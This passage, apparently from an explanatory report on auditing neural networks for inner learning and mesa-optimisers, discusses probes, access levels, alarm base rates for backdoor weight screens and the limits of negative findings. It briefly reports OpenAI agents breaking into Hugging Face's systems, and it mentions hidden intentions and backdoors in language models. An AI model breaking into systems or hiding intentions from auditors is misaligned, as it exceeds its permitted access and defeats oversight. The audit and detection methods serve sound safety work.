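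These results also suggest starting with one hidden layer when time is short. Probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.92 against 0.90). On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less. But one layer isn't always enough, since in another of Goyal and colleagues' tasks the layer closest to the input also added useful information.

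Interventions most often mislead by damaging the network, so the auditor needs to compare them with random shifts. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because the auditor may have changed the wrong units. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. They think this is why edits based on those probes worked less well than changing the path channels directly.

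### Returning to the weights

Labelling some units makes the weights between them easier to interpret. But the labels also determine which weights the auditor groups together, so the expected pattern can easily appear by chance. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels shows how often a similar pattern appears when the labels mean nothing.

Testing a prediction about untried inputs is a stronger check. Suppose every recording of a bandit network came from stable arms and showed a learning rate of 0.1. The auditor finds a gate in the weights that stayed closed in all those recordings. The gate should open when a loss follows a long run of wins, and raise the learning rate to 0.3. If the arm's value is 0.70 at that point, the loss should lower it to 0.49, compared with 0.63 at the old rate. The auditor writes down both numbers, then gives the network that history and measures the result.

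The most common false result in an audit is a successful prediction that the rival rules would also have made. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a riskier prediction, that scaling up the Sokoban network's path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4 would help it hold longer plans. The modified network then solved a 40-by-40 level.

### What each kind of access supports

Few auditors can carry out all six steps. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators can currently only send queries and observe the outputs. The table shows which steps an auditor can carry out with each kind of access.

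| Access | What the auditor may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The network improves from reward on these tasks, and its choices rule out certain rules | Where it stores what it learns, and which of the remaining rules it uses |
| Weights that the auditor may not run | The weights match a known learning rule, or a screen has flagged them | Whether the rule operates on realistic inputs, or whether the alarm is false |
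| Recorded activity only | In these episodes, activity tracked value and changed after rewards as the rule predicts | Whether that activity caused the choices, and what happens on other inputs |
| Full access | The network learns from reward by this rule on inputs of this kind | Inputs unlike those tested, and what the network's objective is |

The usual names for these kinds of access can be confusing because papers use them differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts access to hidden activity as "grey-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. An auditor should therefore list exactly what the developer provided.

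Someone who has a language model's weights and is allowed to run them can recompute its hidden states from a complete record of the text. Anyone else can't get the activity needed for step 3 from a log of what the model wrote.

An auditor who can only query the network also has to trust that the developer has frozen the weights and is returning the right network's answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported a small classifier's answer to a different input. Probes given only the classifier's final prediction detected these substitutions no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries. Detection improved when the probes had access to the classifier's raw score and hidden layers.

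Investigators may have to rely on records after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Under such conditions, investigators can describe what a model did, but they can't scramble its rewards to see whether it would have acted differently.

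### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an auditor screens the weights of 10,000 networks, looking for a property that 1 in 100 of them has. The screen catches 94% of the networks that have it and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which are the rates Kabra and colleagues reported for their weight reader.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Doesn't have it | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
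| Total | 2,074 | 7,926 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 alarms are right, or about 4.5%. The same calculation in proportions is

(0.01 × 0.94) / (0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.0094 / 0.2074

If half the networks had the property, as in Kabra and colleagues' test set, about 82% of alarms would be correct. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hidden intentions in language models. In its GPT-4.1 example, the share of alarms that were correct fell sharply when only 5% of cases had a hidden intention.

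The 94% and 20% come from tests for backdoors that Kabra and colleagues planted in networks of about 2,000 weights. The rates for finding inner optimisers could be much better or worse. Even for backdoors, the false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test used only 50 clean networks. It could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%, so the share of correct alarms in the example could be from about 8% down to 3%.

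The false-alarm rate can also change with the training method. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared clean networks with others trained by a different recipe. A weight-based statistic wrongly flagged 2 of 6, but flagged none after a correction for the overall size of the weight changes. Six networks are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is a good reason to recalibrate a screen before using it on another developer's networks.

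Nobody knows how common inner RL procedures are, but it surely depends on how the networks were trained. In the Harlow task, 14 of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 50 networks became one-trial learners. If the screen had the same error rates on a group like that, about 65% of its alarms would be correct. Before deciding how seriously to take an alarm, the auditor should therefore find out whether the network was trained on many related tasks with rewards among its inputs.

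A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it has the same error rates, it flags about 88 of the 94 networks that have the property and 396 of the 1,980 that don't, so about 18% of the networks flagged twice have the property. If the second test were instead a carefully controlled frozen-weight test that caught 90% of learners and wrongly flagged only 1% of other networks (both numbers are invented), about 85 correct alarms and 20 false ones would remain, and 81% would be right.

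The two tests can easily fail to be independent. If the second is another weight screen that uses the same statistic, it may flag exactly the same networks, leaving the share of correct alarms at 4.5%. The frozen-weight test is a better choice because it measures behaviour, although an unusual training method could still cause errors in both tests.

### What a negative finding means

The value of a negative finding depends on whether the test would have found a learner if there had been one.

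Suppose an auditor who can only query the network picks 300 tasks at random from a large set, tests each one reliably and finds no learning. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that the network learns on fewer than 1% of the tasks in that set, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This doesn't cover tasks outside the set. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also warns that a deployed model's guardrails can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can leave evaluators with too little data.

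When the auditor has the weights but may not run them, the meaning of a negative result depends on the method. In the screening example, only 6 of the 7,926 unflagged networks have the property, so a negative result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.08%. However, the probability was already low, and the calculation assumes that the error rates apply to the network being audited. If the auditor instead compared the weights with a known learning rule, a mismatch rules out only that form of the rule. Nobody has a fast method that can rule out every possible circuit.

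When working from recorded activity, the auditor should first check whether learning from reward would have improved performance in any of the episodes. If not, the recording is not evidence for or against learning. If learning would have helped but performance stayed flat, that is evidence against learning on those tasks. Failing to decode a value is much weaker evidence, because a network can play well without storing its beliefs in a form that is easy to decode, as Kuo and colleagues found.

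With full access, the auditor can measure how often the whole procedure misses a learner. The auditor can train 20 networks of the same design that are known to learn from reward, mix them with others that don't, and have a colleague hide which is which. If the procedure finds 18 of the 20 learners but no learning in the suspect network, the auditor can report both results. This is more useful than reporting that the network contains no inner optimiser, which no finite set of tests could establish for every input.

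### Why a learning rule doesn't reveal an objective

Suppose that during a bandit network's training, a light came on every time an arm gave a reward. One network might learn from the reward, r, and another from the light, l, which is 1 when the light is on:

V becomes V + 0.1(r − V)

V becomes V + 0.1(l − V)

As long as the light and the reward occur together, both networks make the same choices and have the same phase plot and learning rate. The auditor could identify the learning rule correctly and still not know which signal drives it. To find out, the auditor can make one arm turn on the light and the other give the reward. The first network will come to prefer the arm that gives the reward, and the second will come to prefer the arm that turns on the light.

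Hubinger and colleagues separate three kinds of objective that an auditor might confuse. The base objective is the standard that training used to select the network. The mesa-objective is the standard that a mesa-optimiser uses to choose among its own options. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Any system has one, even a bottle cap. Under their definition, a network that learns but doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it makes no sense to ask whether its mesa-objective is safe.

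A mesa-objective that differs from the base objective isn't necessarily harmful. For example, the Sokoban network's path strength doesn't account for the penalty for each step, and Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and procedures generalise to the real world, and a network that can only choose between two simulated arms can do little harm, however well it learns.

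A network can also be dangerous without learning anything after training. A fixed response to a particular input could cause serious harm, and the frozen-weight test would not detect it because there would be no improvement to measure.
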